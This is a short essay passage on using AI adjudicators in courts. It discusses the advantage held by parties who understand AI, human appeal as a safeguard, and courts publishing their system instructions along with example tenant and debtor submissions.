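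A fair AI adjudicator would also have to keep parties who understand AI from gaining an unfair advantage over those who don't. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) raises this problem and calls the possibility of appeal to a human judge an important safeguard. A court could also publish the instructions it gives its system, with examples of clear submissions from tenants and debtors. Law firms would read them too, but they could already work out much of this information from their own cases.
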